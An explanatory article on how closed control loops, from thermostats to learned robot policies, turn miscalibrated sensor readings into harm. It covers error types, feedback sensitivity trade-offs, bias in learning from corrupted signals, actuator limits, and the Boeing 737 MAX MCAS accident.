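# Limiting the harm when an AI system acts on miscalibrated sensors in a closed loop

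## What is a closed loop, and what does it mean for its sensor to be miscalibrated?

In a closed loop, a system's actions change what its sensors read next, and those readings decide its next actions. Examples include a car's cruise control, a pump that doses insulin from a glucose sensor under the skin, and a robot arm that steers its gripper by camera. Engineers like feedback because it corrects for things nobody predicted, such as a hill or a late meal. But when a sensor is wrong in a consistent way, the system works steadily towards the wrong result, and each action affects the next wrong reading. Control engineers have long studied how far the resulting harm can go and what stops it. These questions now matter for AI safety too, as neural networks take over parts of these loops.

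A heated room has all the parts of a closed loop. The *state* is the true condition of the thing being controlled, here the air temperature. The *sensor*, a thermometer, produces a reading of the state. The *controller* compares the reading with a target and sends a command to the *actuator*, a heater, which carries it out and so changes the state. There is usually also a human supervisor, here whoever lives in the room and can turn the heating off.

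Suppose the target is 20 °C and the room is at 20 °C, but the thermometer reads 3 degrees low. The heater already replaces the heat that leaks outside, and every 15 minutes the controller adds enough extra heat to close half the gap between the reading and the target. The first reading is 17 °C, so the controller warms the room to 21.5 °C. The next reading is 18.5 °C, which takes the room to 22.25 °C, and the one after that is 19.25 °C, which takes it to about 22.6 °C. The room eventually settles at 23 °C. The thermometer then reads 20 °C, so the controller stops adding extra heat, and someone checking the display would see no sign of a fault.

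In an open loop, the same thermometer does much less damage. A boiler on a timer runs for two hours whatever the thermometer reads. A weather station with this thermometer records temperatures that are 3 degrees too low, but somebody can correct the log later, whereas the closed loop has already made the room 3 degrees too warm.

### The kinds of sensor error

Miscalibration is a systematic difference between what a sensor reports and the true value. (Machine learning researchers also use "calibration" in a separate sense, for the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.) The JCGM, the joint committee that maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part of the error that stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats the measurement. The rest is random error, or noise. IUPAC's *systematic error*, an entry in the chemists'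 international glossary, defines it as the mean of infinitely many measurements of the same thing minus the true value, since noise averages out to zero.

The difference is large in practice. If noise scatters independent readings by about 1 degree, the mean of 100 readings scatters by only 0.1 degree, because the scatter shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. Averaging even a million readings leaves an offset of 3 degrees unchanged. Some averaging happens automatically in a loop, because a room full of air and furniture warms too slowly to respond to every fluctuation in the thermometer's readings. This averaging is only partial because the controller has to act before it is complete. A car, for example, travels a good distance in the time it takes to collect 100 readings.

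Most systematic errors fit one line of algebra. Write *x* for the true value and *y* for the reading:

*y* = *k* · *x* + *d* + noise

A perfect sensor has *k* = 1 and *d* = 0. *Research on Damage Analysis of Key Parts of UAV Flight Control System* (2023), a study of drone sensors, sorts faults by how they change these two numbers. An *offset* leaves *k* at 1 and gives *d* a constant nonzero value, as in the heated room. A *gain error* moves *k* away from 1. A thermometer that reports 85% of the true Celsius value also reads 17 in a room at 20 °C, so a single check at that temperature cannot distinguish this gain error from the offset. The two faults behave differently in the loop, though. With the gain error, the room settles at 23.5 °C, and the excess falls to 1.8 degrees when the occupant lowers the target to 10 °C for the night.

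*Drift* is an error that changes with time. In the drone study, only *d* changes, while *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019), a survey, uses the word for a change in either number. *Instrumental drift*, from the vocabulary of the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), adds that the change must come from the instrument itself and not from the quantity it measures. That condition is hard to check from inside a loop. As the thermometer ages, the controller keeps its reading at 20 while the room's actual temperature drifts. The only sign is that the heater works a little harder each month, which also happens as winter approaches.

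Real sensors have several of these errors at once. *Customizable Stochastic High Fidelity Model of the Sensors and Camera* (2021) models the instruments of a small autonomous aircraft, including the accelerometers and gyroscopes that track its motion. The largest error in these motion sensors is an offset that differs from one run to the next. They also have a drift, typically a tenth as large, that wanders over periods of about a minute. An alignment procedure removes most of the offset, but no such procedure can remove the drift, which engineers can only describe statistically.

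A *frozen reading* does not fit the algebra, because the reading no longer depends on *x*. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home devices, defines it as a fixed value that the sensor holds for some period, and notes that the value may be well within the expected range. If the thermometer freezes at 17 °C, the gap of 3 degrees never closes. The room goes to 21.5, 23, 24.5 and 26 °C within the hour, and keeps getting hotter until the heater reaches its limit or somebody opens a window. The actions no longer change the reading, so the closed loop has become an open one. If the thermometer froze at 20 °C instead, it would appear accurate, but the room would get cold at the first frost.

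The last kind is an accurate sensor in the wrong place. *Development of FDD-ON* (2026), a fault vocabulary for ventilation systems, lists "location error" separately from bias and drift. An accurate thermometer beside a draughty window measures the temperature there, which may be 3 degrees colder than at the sofa. For cameras and radar, the mounting angle matters as much as the position. A radar that has turned one degree on its bracket places a car 100 metres ahead about 1.7 metres to the side of its true position, roughly half the width of a lane. For a car 10 metres ahead, the error is 17 centimetres.

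### Where miscalibration sits among sensor faults

Sensor readings can be wrong for many reasons. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on the cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) that self-driving cars use to sense their surroundings. It sorts the faults into five categories by root cause. The group, at Politecnico di Milano, has also released a toolkit that injects these faults into recorded data.

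- Hardware faults are damage and ageing in the sensor itself, such as dead pixels or a laser that loses power.
- Environmental faults come from outside: fog, glare, mud on the lens.
- Calibration faults are wrong or drifting values in the parameters that govern how the sensor forms its image and how it lines up with the vehicle, such as focal length, colour balance and mounting angle.
- Software faults arise in the sensor's own firmware, before any neural network receives the data. Lost packets and late timestamps belong here.
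- Combined faults, which the group calls synergistic, are interactions between the others, such as a cracked lens that lets moisture in.

The combined category is the most speculative of the five because the group paired single faults to create its entries rather than collecting them from recorded cases.

Sorting errors by cause helps people repair the car, but the controller receives only the effect, and different causes can produce the same effect. If a camera frame reaches the controller a tenth of a second late, a car travelling at 30 metres per second will place every stationary object ahead 3 metres too far away. The taxonomy lists this delay under software, but in the loop it acts as a distance offset that grows with speed.

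Calibration faults are unusually hard to notice. A knock or a repair can cause one suddenly, while ageing and vibration cause others gradually. Possenti and colleagues call the gradual ones insidious because the car keeps driving while its sensors slowly fall out of agreement, and each sensor still appears to work normally on its own. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) uses the term "silent failure" for any case in which an autonomous system acts with high apparent confidence on a wrong picture of the world, with no crash or error message. The room at 23 °C with 20 on its display is one example.

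Two standards for road vehicles separate malfunctions from problems such as fog and glare. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. It defines a *fault* as an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, an *error* as a discrepancy between a measured or computed value and the correct one, and a *failure* as the end of the intended behaviour. A corroded contact in the thermometer would be the fault, the missing 3 degrees the error, and the loss of temperature control the failure. A camera facing a low sun has no fault in this sense, because it works as built even though it cannot deliver a usable picture of the car ahead.

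A second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses hazards that arise even when a system has none of the faults covered by ISO 26262. Its first example of a cause is the inability to perceive the environment correctly. Miscalibration falls mainly under ISO 26262, though Possenti and colleagues concede that miscalibration caused by ageing could fall under either standard.

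If the controller has the wrong distance to the car ahead, it will brake too late whether the cause was the sun or a loose bracket, so the Milan group uses "fault" for both. The distinction still matters to the people who have to prevent the accident, because a mechanic can tighten a bracket, whereas glare calls for a better design or limits on when the system may drive. Conditions such as fog also pass on their own, while a loose bracket stays loose until somebody checks it. Spoofing, in which an attacker feeds a sensor false signals, has the same effect on the controller, but ISO 21448 does not cover cybersecurity threats.

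### What it means to bound the harm

The size of a sensor error, the size of the deviation it causes in the state, and the severity of the harm are separate quantities. In the heated room, an offset of 3 degrees produced a deviation of 3 degrees, but a frozen reading that began with the same error produced a deviation that kept growing. The severity of the harm depends on the circumstances as well as the size of the deviation. A car half a metre off its line can kill a cyclist beside it, but harms nobody on an empty road. Engineers therefore define a *safe set*, the states in which no harm occurs, and ask whether the deviation can take the system outside it.

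Bounding the harm means limiting the worst outcome over a stated range of sensor errors. A company can lower the average error without limiting the worst outcome. If a manufacturer halves the average thermometer error across a thousand homes, but one thermometer can still get stuck reading 17, the worst room gets just as hot as before.

Or, who heads a company called STATE16, writes the worst-case requirement down in a form common in control theory. Express each safety condition as a number *c* that is zero or negative when the condition holds. Let *U* be the set of all true states compatible with the current reading, given the largest error the sensor may have. For a proposed action *a*, calculate

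*q*(*a*) = the largest value of *c*(*a*, *s*) over every condition and every state *s* in *U*

and allow the action only if *q*(*a*) is zero or less. The action then has to be safe in all the states that might be the true one, including the unlikely ones.

His example is a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second. It travels 0.3 metres before it reacts and 0.45 metres while it brakes, so with a margin of 0.2 metres it needs 0.95 metres of clear floor. Its range sensor reads 1.1 metres, but the reading could be off by 0.3 metres either way. If the reading is exact, the robot has enough room. In the worst case the obstacle is 0.8 metres away and the robot would stop inside the margin, so it has to slow down. At 1 metre per second it needs about 0.76 metres, which is safe for any error in that range. Allowing for the largest error also makes the robot slower when the sensor is right.

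If the thermometer in the heated room is never wrong by more than 3 °C in either direction, a room that starts between 17 and 23 °C will stay in that range, however the error varies within those limits. At each step, the controller moves the room's temperature halfway towards the temperature at which the thermometer would read 20 °C. Both temperatures are between 17 and 23 °C, so the point halfway between them is too.

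This guarantee covers offset, drift and noise together, as long as their sum stays within 3 degrees. It fails for the frozen thermometer. After one step the room is at 21.5 °C and the reading is still 17, so the error has already reached 4.5 degrees, and the controller's own action increased it. Any such guarantee therefore depends on whether the assumed range of errors is realistic. Sometimes there is decent evidence for the range. The survey of self-calibration methods cites a data sheet that puts the gain drift of electrochemical sensors at no more than 5% a year, but no comparable data sheet covers the error caused by somebody knocking a sensor's bracket.

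### Which of these systems are AI

A loop counts as an AI system when at least one part of it has learned its behaviour from data or keeps adjusting it in use, which excludes a room thermostat. In learned perception, a neural network turns camera images into distances and positions. The rest of the loop treats the network's output as a reading, so a network that consistently places pedestrians too far away acts as a sensor with an offset, even if the camera is perfect. In a learned *policy*, the controller itself is trained. Current examples include vision-language-action models, large networks that map camera images and a written instruction to robot commands. Adaptive controllers, which retune their own parameters as they run, also count, and wrong readings can lead them to build the error into their settings.

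Many of the best-documented accidents involve conventional automation with none of these parts. They still show what a wrong reading can do in a loop outside the laboratory, because the arithmetic of the heated room doesn't depend on where the controller's rule came from. It requires a wrong reading, a command that follows from that reading, and an actuator strong enough to change the state.

They are less useful for predicting how a learned component will respond to a particular wrong reading. The thermostat's rule is to close half the gap, so anyone can work out what it does at a reading of 17. An engineer has no such rule for predicting what a network trained only on images from a correctly mounted camera will do when the camera tilts. ISO lists weak robustness to variations in sensor input among the causes of hazardous behaviour in fault-free systems, and adds that these causes are particularly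 relevant to machine learning.

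## When does feedback contain a sensor error, and when does it enlarge it?

A thermostat's rule is simple enough that a few lines of algebra show what its loop does with a wrong reading. The heated room needs one change first. In the earlier example the heater already replaced whatever heat leaked outside, and now the controller has to do that too. Let *x* be the number of degrees by which the room is warmer than the street, and suppose the room loses a tenth of that difference every 15 minutes. Then

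*x*(*t*+1) = *a* · *x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*)

where *a* = 0.9 and *u*(*t*) is the warming that the heater adds in one step. The controller sets *u* = *k*(*r* − *y*), where *r* is the target, *y* is the reading and *k* is the feedback gain, which says how strongly the controller reacts to a gap. (The letter *k* stood for the sensor's own scale factor in the earlier formula for sensor errors. From here on it belongs to the controller.) The thermometer has a constant offset β, so *y* = *x* + β. Putting the three together gives

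*x*(*t*+1) = (*a* − *k*) · *x*(*t*) + *k* · *r* − *k* · β

The room has settled when *x* no longer changes from one step to the next. Setting *x*(*t*+1) equal to *x*(*t*) and solving for *x* shows that the offset moves the resting state by

−*k*β / (1 − *a* + *k*)

The minus sign means that a thermometer that reads low makes the room too warm. The shift is half the offset at *k* = 0.1 and nine tenths of it at *k* = 0.9, so a thermometer that reads 3 degrees low makes the room 1.5 degrees too warm under the gentle controller and 2.7 degrees too warm under the aggressive one. In the earlier example, *a* was 1, which makes the fraction 1 for any gain, so that room ended up a full 3 degrees too warm.

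The room also overheats more slowly under the gentle controller. At *k* = 0.1, the distance to the new resting state shrinks by a fifth per step, so after 45 minutes the room is only about 0.7 degrees too warm. At *k* = 0.9, it reaches the full 2.7 degrees above target in the first 15 minutes.

Low gain leaves the room short of its target, because the same fraction applies to the target. With *k* = 0.1, a room that should be 20 degrees warmer than the street is only 10 degrees warmer. One remedy is to add a constant baseline command, enough to hold the room at the target in normal weather. The baseline doesn't change the shift caused by the offset.

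The more common remedy is *integral action*, in which the controller bases its command on a running total of the gaps. As Åström points out in *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020), a set of lecture slides, such a loop can settle only where the gap is zero. Any remaining gap would keep changing the total, and therefore the command. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, this requires a stable loop and an actuator with enough authority to close the gap.

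Integral action is popular because it keeps a lasting disturbance, such as a window left ajar, from having a lasting effect on the temperature. But it does this by bringing the *reading* *y* to the target *r*. When *y* = *r*, the true temperature is *x* = *r* − β, so the room misses the target by the sensor's full offset β.

### Noise is easier on a gentle loop

Now replace the offset with random noise of standard deviation σ, independent from one reading to the next. Each step keeps a fraction (*a* − *k*) of the old deviation and adds *k* times the new noise. Once the spread has settled, its variance *V* has to satisfy

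*V* = (*a* − *k*)² · *V* + *k*²σ²

so the standard deviation of the room's temperature is *k*σ / √(1 − (*a* − *k*)²). At *k* = 0.1 this is about 0.17σ. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 degrees, the room wanders by about half a degree, whereas an offset of 3 degrees moves it by 1.5. A gentle controller leaves more time for the noise to average out.

At *k* = 0.9 the advantage is gone and the room's temperature scatters by 0.9σ. At *k* = 1.5 the loop is still stable, but the scatter is about 1.9σ, almost twice the thermometer's own. MIT's *Noise Performance* (2024), a lecture on a propeller-driven arm, shows the same pattern in simulation, with the same sensor noise producing more noise in the arm's motion as the gain rises. The lecture also shows that a higher gain suppresses noise entering at the input of the controlled system, but not sensor noise.

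Its remedy is an *observer*, a running model of the arm that blends its own prediction with each new reading. An observer can greatly reduce the effect of noise but does less for an offset.

### Why a loop cannot reject disturbances and ignore its sensor as well

The drawback of a low gain is that it corrects disturbances poorly, and correcting them is the purpose of feedback. Boyd's Stanford lecture *Feedback control systems* gives the example of an electric heater meant to hold a metal plate at 150 °F. The heater's power is set for surroundings at 70 °F. If the surroundings are at 65 °F and the power stays fixed, the plate ends up 5 degrees too cold. A controller with a feedback gain of 10 divides that error by 11, leaving less than half a degree.

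Feedback reduces the sensor's error much less. By Boyd's formula, ten elevenths of it reaches the plate, so a sensor that reads 5 degrees low makes the plate about 4.5 degrees too hot. With fixed power, the same sensor would have no effect on the plate, and Boyd lists this sensitivity to sensor error as a disadvantage of feedback.

Two quantities describe this trade-off in any linear loop. Write *P* for the response of the controlled system to a command and *C* for the response of the controller to a gap. Their product *PC* is the *loop gain*. The *sensitivity* *S* is the fraction of a disturbance that survives the feedback, and the *complementary sensitivity* *T* is the fraction of a sensor error that ends up in the state, with its sign reversed:

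*S* = 1 / (1 + *PC*),  *T* = *PC* / (1 + *PC*),  and so *S* + *T* = 1

In the heated room, a constant command of 1 degree per step would eventually raise the temperature by 10 degrees, so for steady errors *P* is 10 and the loop gain is 10*k*. The table compares the effects, once the temperature has settled, of a draught that cools the room by 0.3 degrees per step and a thermometer that reads 3 degrees low.

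| Control of the heater | Effect of the draught | Effect of the thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed power, no feedback | 3 degrees too cold | none |
| Feedback, *k* = 0.1 | 1.5 degrees too cold | 1.5 degrees too warm |
| Feedback, *k* = 0.9 | 0.3 degrees too cold | 2.7 degrees too warm |
| Integral action | none | 3 degrees too warm |

Tight feedback forces the sensor reading to the target. This counteracts the draught, but it also makes the system follow a bad sensor closely, so any setting that improves one column makes the other worse.

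The sensitivity also determines how much of the fault appears on the display. According to Åström, a sensor error changes the true state by −*T* times the error and the reading by *S* times the error. Under fixed power, the display shows 3 degrees less than normal, which the occupant may well notice. At *k* = 0.9, it shows only 0.3 degrees less, while the room is 2.7 degrees too warm. The two deviations always add up to 3 degrees, so less of the error appears on the display when the loop is tighter.

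Designers can usually avoid the trade-off because *S* and *T* depend on how fast a signal changes. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, explains that designers rarely need both to be small in the same frequency range, since disturbances and targets mostly change slowly while measurement noise mostly changes fast. The standard approach they describe is to make the loop gain large for slow signals and small for fast ones, so that the loop corrects the disturbances but responds little to the noise. At *k* = 0.1, for example, half of a constant error reaches the room, but only about 6% of an error that changes sign at every step does.

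Feedback passes most of a miscalibration into the state. A constant offset has a frequency of zero and drift is close to it, and designers want *T* to be almost 1 in that range. The textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) states that a loop gain above 101 cuts slow disturbances by a factor of 100. The same loop gain puts 99% of a constant sensor offset into the state.

When designers lower *S* at some frequencies, it rises at others, which engineers call the waterbed effect. If a system is stable on its own and its loop gain falls off fast enough at high frequencies, the logarithm of *S*, summed over all frequencies, must be zero. So if *S* is below 1 in one range, it must be above 1 in another, where feedback enlarges disturbances.

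Whether a loop enlarges a sensor error can also depend on the error's frequency. In the heated room at *k* = 1.5, a constant offset shifts the temperature by 94% of the offset, but an error that changes sign at every step shifts it by 3.75 times the error.

### When the error grows

For a constant offset in a room that cools down on its own, the shift is never larger than the offset, because 1 − *a* + *k* is never smaller than *k*. The shift can be larger than the offset if *a* is greater than 1, which means that uncorrected deviations grow. A pole balanced on its end is the standard example.

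With *a* = 1.1, the loop needs a gain above 0.1 to be stable. The formula gives a shift of twice the offset at *k* = 0.2 and three times the offset at *k* = 0.15. The wrong reading pushes the state off target and the instability pushes it further, until the corrections are large enough to balance both. A gentle controller is the worse choice here, because the shift falls to 1.1 times the offset at *k* = 1.1.

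*Gain error.* An offset moves the resting state but leaves the stability of a linear loop alone. A gain error can destroy the stability. Take *a* = 1 and a target of zero, and let the sensor report (1 + *g*) times the true value. The next state is then

*x*(*t*+1) = (1 − *k*(1 + *g*)) · *x*(*t*)

The deviation shrinks only if the factor in front of *x* lies between −1 and 1, so the loop becomes unstable once *k*(1 + *g*) exceeds 2. A controller that closes half the gap per step (*k* = 0.5) can tolerate a sensor that reads almost four times the true deviation. At *k* = 1.5, the loop can tolerate only readings less than a third too high. If the sensor reads 50% too high at that gain, each correction overshoots, and a deviation of 1 becomes −1.25, then 1.56, then −1.95, until an actuator reaches its limit or something breaks.

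A sensor that under-reports makes the loop sluggish instead. But if it reports the wrong sign, for instance because someone swapped two wires, then 1 + *g* is negative and every correction increases the error, whatever the gain.

*Rotation.* In two dimensions a sensor can be right about distance and wrong about direction. Picture a robot hand on a table and a camera above it that measures the gap between the hand and a cup. Someone has remounted the camera with a twist of θ degrees. At each step the controller moves the hand by a fraction *k* of the measured gap, and the movement is θ degrees off course. The old gap, the movement and the new gap form a triangle, so by the law of cosines each step multiplies the length of the gap by

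√(1 − 2*k* cos θ + *k*²)

The hand approaches the cup if this factor is less than 1, which requires *k* < 2 cos θ. At *k* = 0.5, the twist must be less than about 75 degrees. With an accurate camera, half the gap remains after each step at this gain. With a 30-degree twist, 62% remains, and the hand spirals in and reaches the cup exactly. At 80 degrees, it spirals outwards by about 4% per step. Higher gains tolerate less twist, and at *k* = 1.8 a twist of 26 degrees is too much.

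A large rotation in the camera's measurements may cause no lasting harm in a loop where a small offset would persist. This holds only if the camera measures the gap between the hand and the cup. If it measures only the hand's position, and the cup's position comes from a stored table of coordinates, the hand settles in the wrong place. For a cup half a metre from the centre of rotation, a 5-degree rotation leaves the hand about 4.4 centimetres off.

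The hand's path to the cup also matters. If the hand starts 40 centimetres from the cup and the camera has a 30-degree twist, the first movement takes it 10 centimetres to the side, where there may be a glass. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues argue that stability is too weak a test because a stable system can still swerve out of its lane before it recovers. They measure how far the system strays from its ideal trajectory over a limited period. By that measure, the hand fails if the glass is within 10 centimetres of its ideal path, even though the loop is stable and the final error is zero.

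With *a* = 1, delaying an accurate reading by one step halves the highest stable gain from 2 to 1, and a second step of delay lowers it to about 0.62. For a target of zero, the loop with one step of delay is *x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* · *x*(*t*−1). Solutions of the form *z* to the power *t* satisfy *z*² − *z* + *k* = 0. The loop is stable when both roots are smaller than 1 in size. Their product is *k*, and for positive gains both are that small only when *k* is below 1.

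Delay also reduces the loop's tolerance for other errors. At *k* = 0.8, a loop with fresh readings stays stable until the sensor over-reports by 150%. With readings one step old, an over-report of 25% is enough to make it unstable. A designer who checks sensor accuracy and computer speed separately may find both acceptable and still have a loop that oscillates.

Delay combined with natural instability is worse still. Åström estimates that a person, with a neural lag of about 0.07 seconds, can robustly balance a pole only if it is longer than about half a metre, because shorter poles fall too fast. A camera system with a delay of 0.02 seconds could balance poles as short as about 4 centimetres.

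Åström and Murray give a limit that applies to every linear controller. If uncorrected deviations grow at rate *p* and the delay is τ, then *T* reaches at least *e* to the power *p*τ at some frequency. For a 10-centimetre stick and a lag of 0.07 seconds, this is 2. Any linear controller that keeps the stick upright therefore at least doubles sensor errors at some frequency, and better tuning can only change which frequency that is.

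Errors accumulate when a robot arm follows relative commands, which specify a change, such as 1 centimetre further than now. They do not accumulate under absolute commands, which specify a position, such as 30 centimetres from the base. Suppose the arm carries out every command with an error of 0.2 millimetres in the same direction. After 100 absolute commands it is still 0.2 millimetres off, but after 100 relative commands it is 2 centimetres off. Random errors of the same size would partly cancel, leaving the arm about 2 millimetres off after 100 relative commands.

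A sensor that measures the arm's actual position stops the error from accumulating. If the controller closes half the remaining gap with each move, its gain is 0.5, and the standing error is the error per move divided by that gain. An error of 0.2 millimetres per move therefore leaves a standing error of 0.4 millimetres. Whether a sensor measures actual position also matters for learned robot controllers, because many of them issue relative commands.

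A sensor that measures only movement cannot stop error from accumulating and may cause the accumulation. A gyroscope measures how fast a vehicle is turning, and software adds up these measurements to get a heading. An offset of 0.01 degrees per second adds up to 36 degrees in an hour. If the controller holds the calculated heading steady, the vehicle turns 36 degrees in the opposite direction from the offset.

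### Learning from data that the error has shaped

In all these loops, the controller's rule stays fixed while the state changes. Some AI systems also run a much slower loop, in which they record their sensor readings while they act and then retrain on them. A wrong reading can then change the rule itself.

Whether learning corrects a sensor error or absorbs it depends on which sensor scores the results. A robot whose camera places everything 3 centimetres too far to the left will miss its first grasps. If a pressure sensor in the gripper records whether it holds anything, the policy can learn to cancel the error by aiming 3 centimetres further right. (If a mechanic later straightens the camera, the robot will miss to the right instead.) If the camera also judges success, by checking whether the gripper reached the place where the object appeared to be, missed grasps count as successes and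 make up the robot's new training data.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, study what happens when the signal that a system learns from has a persistent bias. Their simplest case is ordinary gradient descent, the step-by-step method behind most neural network training, with a constant error *b* added to every update:

θ(*t*+1) = θ(*t*) − η · (∇*L*(θ(*t*)) + *b*)

Here θ stands for the system's parameters, *L* measures how poorly the system performs with them, ∇*L* is the slope of *L*, and η is the step size. If *L* is shaped like a bowl and the steps are small enough, training converges smoothly to the point where ∇*L* = −*b*. The true optimum is where ∇*L* = 0, so training ends with the wrong parameters even though it appears to have gone well.

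This is integral action again, because the parameters are a running total of all past updates and stop changing only when the update signal, including its bias, reaches zero. With a single parameter and a bowl-shaped objective of curvature *c*, a bias *b* shifts the result by −*b*/*c*, so the same bias causes a larger error where the curvature is smaller. Real neural networks don't have bowl-shaped objectives, and Zhang and colleagues claim only that the problem can occur.

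The researchers biased rewards, updates and labels rather than a sensor, so their experiments bear on miscalibrated cameras only by analogy. In one experiment, they trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to hop, using correct rewards for the first million steps. They then subtracted 1 from every reward for another 250,000 to one million steps, but still measured performance with the correct rewards. Performance fell by 30% to 42%, while the policy kept updating and the training showed no numerical breakdown.

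Subtracting the same amount from every reward probably did harm partly because a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls over, so a lower reward per step makes staying upright worth less. The damage did not grow steadily with exposure, and each figure is an average over only five runs.

In a second experiment, the rewards were correct, but the group randomly reversed the sign of the *advantage*, the estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected. The effect depended strongly on the share of signs reversed. At 30%, Hopper's results ranged from a gain of 1% to a loss of 21%, and Walker, a two-legged robot, improved. At 50%, Hopper lost between 53% and 84%, and Walker between 10% and 44%. At 70%, both lost about 98% after a million steps.

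The gain-error formula explains this pattern. If a fraction *p* of the signs is wrong, the average signal is 1 − 2*p* times the correct one. At 30% that factor is 0.4, so the signal is weaker but still points the right way. At 50% it is zero, which leaves only noise, and at 70% it is −0.4, which reverses the signal, as with the swapped wires. The collapse at 70% is therefore expected. The runs at 30% are more informative because they suggest that learning can tolerate considerable corruption as long as the average signal still has the right sign.

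A third experiment resembles a sensor with a gain error. The group fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on school mathematics problems and multiplied the final answers to all questions about percentages, ratios and fractions by 1.25. Accuracy on those questions fell from 67% to 11% after 1,000 training steps and later to about 6%. Over the same period, the training loss, the usual measure of progress, fell from 0.237 to 0.007. Accuracy on the other questions fell only from 77% to about 70%, so a general test could easily have missed the problem.

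The group also ran a version with feedback. After 200 steps of biased training, the model answered its own training questions every 500 steps. For a random fifth of the questions, the next training label was either the correct answer or the inflated one, whichever was closer to the model's answer, unless the model's answer was far from both. Accuracy on the affected questions fell from 31% when this feedback began to 13% after another 1,500 steps. The correct answer was still available for every question, but the model's earlier mistakes increasingly determined which answer it would learn from.

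Collecting more data does not necessarily correct such an error. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a program searched a five-dimensional space for the best region, using earlier measurements to choose each new one. In 19 of 20 runs, it settled on a good, easily found region and ranked it above a better one that was narrow and remote. Adding ten accurate measurements at random places corrected none of those 19 runs. Adding five near the better region corrected all of them, but those five places were chosen with prior knowledge of where that region was.

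## How far do the limits of the actuators cap the harm?

When the thermometer in the heated room stuck at 17 °C, the heater's maximum output capped how hot the room got. The room loses a tenth of its temperature difference from the street at each step, so keeping it at its target, 20 degrees above the street, takes 2 degrees of heating per step. A heater that supplies at most 3 degrees per step can keep the room at most 30 degrees above the street, so even a permanently stuck thermometer makes it at most 10 degrees too warm. This limit would be the same if the controller were an unpredictable neural network.

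The same heater does not protect against a thermometer that reads 3 degrees low. With integral action, the room ends up 3 degrees too warm, and holding it there takes only 2.3 degrees of warming per step. A limit on the actuator helps mainly against faults that push the controller to an extreme, such as a frozen reading or swapped wires. It also helps when a gain error makes a loop unstable, as in the earlier example where every correction overshot. If each correction there is limited to 1 degree, a small deviation grows only until the temperature swings about half a degree either way.

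*Actuator authority* is how far, how fast and how often an actuator can change the system's state. The harm also depends on whether anyone can undo the change. For example, an overheated room cools on its own, but nobody can withdraw a dose of insulin once it has been given.

A simple bound covers size and speed. Let *A* be the total distance the actuator can travel in the harmful direction, *r* its highest speed, and *T* the time until a person or a safety device stops it. Then

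distance travelled in the wrong direction ≤ the smaller of *A* and *r* · *T*

If a movement of size *A* is harmless, nobody has to notice the fault. Otherwise safety depends on *T*.

Designers often limit each action instead of the total. If the actuator may move a distance *c* at a time and must then pause for *p* seconds, its average speed over many cycles is

*c* / (*c*/*r* + *p*)

A smaller *c* slows the actuator down, but with enough repetitions it still travels the whole distance *A*.

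### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes show that limiting each action may not limit the total effect if the action can be repeated. Both involved MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System of the Boeing 737 MAX. MCAS is flight control software that follows fixed rules written by engineers and contains no AI. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), Boeing added it because the larger engines made the control column feel too light in some manoeuvres, such as the approach to a stall. A wing stalls when its *angle of attack*, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, becomes too large. If the measured angle was high while the pilots flew by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

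Lion Air flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, states that a workshop had miscalibrated the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor during an earlier repair. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight, and on this flight it used the left. From the take-off run to the end of the recording, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right.

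At one point the left sensor read 18 degrees and the right one −3. Pushing the nose down lowered the left reading, as feedback should. But to bring that reading back to normal, MCAS would have had to push the true angle of attack about 21 degrees below normal, and no airliner can keep flying at that angle.

MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. In Boeing's early design, each activation could move it by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests showed that MCAS had to move the stabiliser further at low speed, where it has less effect, so Boeing raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser's full nose-down range is 4.2 degrees from its zero position.

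Under the lower limit, a single MCAS activation ended after 2.2 seconds, so a slow response from the pilots could not have increased the stabiliser movement. Under the higher limit, an activation could continue for more than nine seconds, and the movement depended on how quickly the crew responded. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, in which time MCAS could move the stabiliser 0.81 degrees. The US accident investigators at the NTSB later concluded that neither accident crew had reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed. The first activation on Lion Air 610 lasted about ten seconds and moved the stabiliser 2.3 degrees, close to the maximum of 2.5. The aircraft lost about 600 feet.

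The captain then had the flaps extended again, which disabled MCAS for almost three minutes. The repeated activations began when the flaps came up again. The pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on their control wheels, which move the same stabiliser. But releasing a switch also reset MCAS, which would have activated only once if the pilots had never used the switches. If the reading was still high five seconds after the release, MCAS moved the stabiliser again from its current position, by up to the full limit.

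KNKT points out that two uncorrected MCAS activations of 2.5 degrees were enough to move the stabiliser from the zero position to the stop. With a limit of 0.6 degrees per activation, it would have taken seven. Lion Air 610's stabiliser started 6.1 degrees from the stop. If the pilots had only touched the trim switch briefly between activations, MCAS could have moved it that far in about 33 seconds. Under the 0.6-degree limit it would have taken about 73 seconds, so cutting the limit to about a quarter would have little more than doubled the time.

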